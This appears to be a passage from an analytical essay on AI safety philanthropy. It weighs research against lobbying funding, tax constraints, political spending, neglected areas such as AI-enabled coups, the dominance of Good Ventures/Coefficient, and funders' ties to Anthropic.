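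Ord's estimates would support a larger share for biosecurity. He rated AI about three times as risky as engineered pandemics, so with equal tractability and no other donors, the ideal ratio of AI to biosecurity funding would be 3 to 1 rather than 5.5 to 1. The next dollar would then do nearly twice as much good in biosecurity as in AI. That difference is well within the error of Ord's estimates, and Coefficient may think that AI projects are more tractable or that AI risk is higher than Ord estimated.

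Funders have responded to shorter forecasts by spending faster as well as by changing what they fund. Observer reports that Good Ventures, Coefficient's main backer, held about $10 billion in November 2025. If it gives $1 billion to AI work in 2026, it will spend about 10% of its assets on that cause alone, compared with the maximum of 3% that Cook and Corlouer estimated for funders in 2022.

### Research or political advocacy

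Averages for a whole cause can hide large differences within it. *Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026) argues that research groups have plenty of money while groups that lobby for AI safety have very little. In 2025 the research nonprofit FAR.AI secured more than $30 million and the training programme MATS received nearly $40 million. The largest AI safety lobbying group the post identified spent $310,000 on lobbying, while the AI industry spent more than $100 million. Another donor's *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) also calls policy and advocacy much more neglected than technical research.

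American tax law contributes to the gap. Donations to ordinary charities, known as 501(c)(3) organisations, are tax-deductible, but these charities can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. Groups known as 501(c)(4) organisations can lobby without limit, but gifts to them aren't deductible, and most private foundations can give them little or nothing. In the post's example, a donor who earns $5 million a year and gives $1 million to a charity pays about $659,000 after federal tax relief. At the same cost to the donor, a lobbying group would receive only $659,000, so it would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

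The comparison exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because the industry total covers lobbying on every AI issue by hundreds of organisations, while $310,000 is one group's spending. A search for the word "policy", described in the same post, found only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient made in 2025. A reader named at least five more, including grants to GovAI and the Center for a New American Security. The author accepted the correction but noted that these recipients all seemed to be charities, not lobbying groups.

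Another reader thought the real divide was between research and advocacy, because charities that campaign in public, such as PauseAI US, are short of money too. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* blames the closure of CAIP, an advocacy group, partly on the group's hiring mistakes and partly on funders who set too high a standard for advocacy. A reader in Britain with five or six years of lobbying experience had found almost no suitable jobs in AI safety. If others have had the same trouble, money would relieve the shortage in advocacy more easily than in research, where funders are looking for people.

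Political donations have grown since then. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates of both parties in the current American election cycle. One group, Guardrails Alliance, had raised $11.7 million from tech workers and others. Leading the Future, an opposing political fund backed by technology executives and investors, still had more than $31 million at the end of June. The claim that politics receives almost nothing is therefore out of date for elections, but election spending doesn't pay for lobbying after the vote.

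New money should also lower earlier estimates of what political gifts achieve. In October 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political giving, guessed in the forum discussion *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* that gifts to politicians and political action committees could do five times as much good as gifts to the best lobbying groups. If returns are logarithmic, a fivefold rise in gifts to politicians and these committees would remove that advantage.

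Returns may fall more slowly in a contest. Suppose safety donors spend s, their opponents spend o, and influence depends on each side's share of the total. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to

> o ÷ (s + o)²

If opponents spend $100 million and safety donors raise their spending from $10 million to $48 million, the value of another dollar falls by a factor of 1.8, compared with 4.8 under logarithmic returns. But opponents may respond by spending more, and campaigns can do harm. Curi reports that some Democrats think Guardrails Alliance could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI by opposing certain Democrats.

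### Whether technical research still has room

Coefficient's recent grants are the main evidence against the claim that research has no room for more funding. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, almost as much as its total AI commitments in 2024. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Groups can use this much money partly because they can spend it on computing power and on salaries that compete with those at AI companies.

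The growth of Coefficient's technical safety team provides a direct but weak test of whether the field is saturated. Hazell reported that the team tripled in size in about a year and raised its annual grants from $40 million to more than $140 million, while the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If that is right, the field had good projects that nobody had had time to assess. However, the grantmakers were judging their own choices, and the results of most of the grants won't be clear for years.

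Research may also have become more productive. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that better AI systems have given safety researchers new tools, such as ones for checking code mathematically, and that more qualified people want to join the field. When such changes open new opportunities, a dollar can do as much good as it did when the field was smaller.

Both sides could be right, because a research group may have a good use for $10 million while a lobbying group has a better use for $500,000. A small donor who can legally fund both should take that difference into account, but a foundation that can't fund lobbying may still be right to expand research.

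### Neglected questions about advanced AI

In October 2025, MacAskill applied the neglectedness argument to problems that AI safety usually leaves out, including the use of AI to seize political power, the welfare and character of AI systems, persuasion by AI, and rules for using outer space. He suggested that about 15% of people in effective altruism should work mainly outside its traditional causes, rising to 30% or more. He thought an additional person would usually do more good in these areas than in technical safety.

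His case rests partly on the jobs and training already available in technical safety. By his account, some technical safety researchers could start on about $1 million a year including shares, and fellowships were training many more, while newcomers had almost no way into most of the neglected areas. Timing is also part of his case. A 20-year-old student who took three years to become useful would start contributing to AI safety in 2028 at the earliest, perhaps too late to help with alignment, but questions about power or the rights of AI systems would still matter after that.

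MacAskill accepts that the main difficulty is absorptive capacity. These areas have few organisations, so he expected most people to do other work first and switch later. Newcomers would also get little guidance or feedback, and a mistake in a very young field could send later work in the wrong direction. People who can work well under those conditions may be just as valuable in existing AI safety groups.

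Moral views and estimates of takeover risk also affect the choice. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely has less reason to plan for a world in which people keep control. MacAskill acknowledges that he is more interested in these areas than most people are, but reports that some people with much higher estimates of takeover risk agree the areas matter. Preventing AI-enabled coups is also work on existential risk, because a coup could lead to permanent tyranny.

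### When one funder supplies most of the money

Good Ventures, through Coefficient, has supplied more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, so its mistakes and limits can shape the whole field. Coefficient admits that it was slow to recognise that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable. A smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for some of that research.

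In the same article, published in October 2025, Coefficient asked for more AI safety funders, even though its own giving was rising quickly. It said it could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants that Good Ventures made. Such opportunities can exist despite diminishing returns because some groups can't take Good Ventures' money, or would lose influence if they did. For example, a conservative think tank benefits from conservative donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. For these groups, the money available from other donors matters more than the field's total funding.

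For groups that limit their dependence on Good Ventures, an outside gift also makes room for more of its money. Suppose a group takes at most half its budget from Good Ventures, and each dollar it spends does g times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal grant. An outside dollar brings in a second dollar, but Good Ventures would otherwise have spent that dollar elsewhere. The net value is

> 2g − 1

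A group with a g of 1.5 would therefore be at the bottom of Coefficient's range, and a group with a g of 3 would be at the top. A donor who counted both dollars in full would get 3 and 6 instead.

Coefficient published no calculation for its estimate, and it was inviting wealthy donors to use its advice. The estimate also predates the funding growth of 2026. The opportunities Good Ventures can't fund look better by comparison if it is now making weaker grants, but their advantage has shrunk if new donors have already funded them.

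Concerns about reputation also limit what Coefficient funds. *Stop donating to AI safety research* says Coefficient is cautious about politically charged advocacy, especially against particular companies, and cites Todd's observation that Coefficient had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks. That decision may protect its other grantees, but it gives other donors little reason to think the think tanks were ineffective.

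### Ties to AI companies

Donors' personal and financial ties may also influence what gets funded. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes several ties between Coefficient and Anthropic. Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder.

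These ties can't explain why Coefficient began to favour AI safety, because it started funding the field in 2015, years before Anthropic existed. They could still affect which kinds of AI work it supports. A refusal to fund a campaign for a pause is consistent with Elmore's accusation, but it could also reflect doubts that the campaign would work or fear of a political backlash. Grants for work that would cost Anthropic money, such as a campaign for strict, binding rules, would be better evidence of Coefficient's independence than grants for research that the company wants.

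Shared beliefs may matter more than deliberate favouritism. Many people at Anthropic, Coefficient and the groups they support know one another and hold similar views about AI. If Anthropic's staff rely on the same advisers when they give away their shares, the field could gain many donors but few independent judgements. Donors may also sincerely prefer measures that make AI safer without slowing the companies in which they own shares, and give too little to projects that would slow those companies.

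Organizations that receive grants differ on whether they accept money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does accept money from large AI companies. When the Transformer article appeared in March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from these companies' staff. A group that refuses such money will gain less from the expected wave of Anthropic donations than groups that accept it, so a gift from a donor with no ties to AI companies may be worth more to it than one would expect from the field's total funding.
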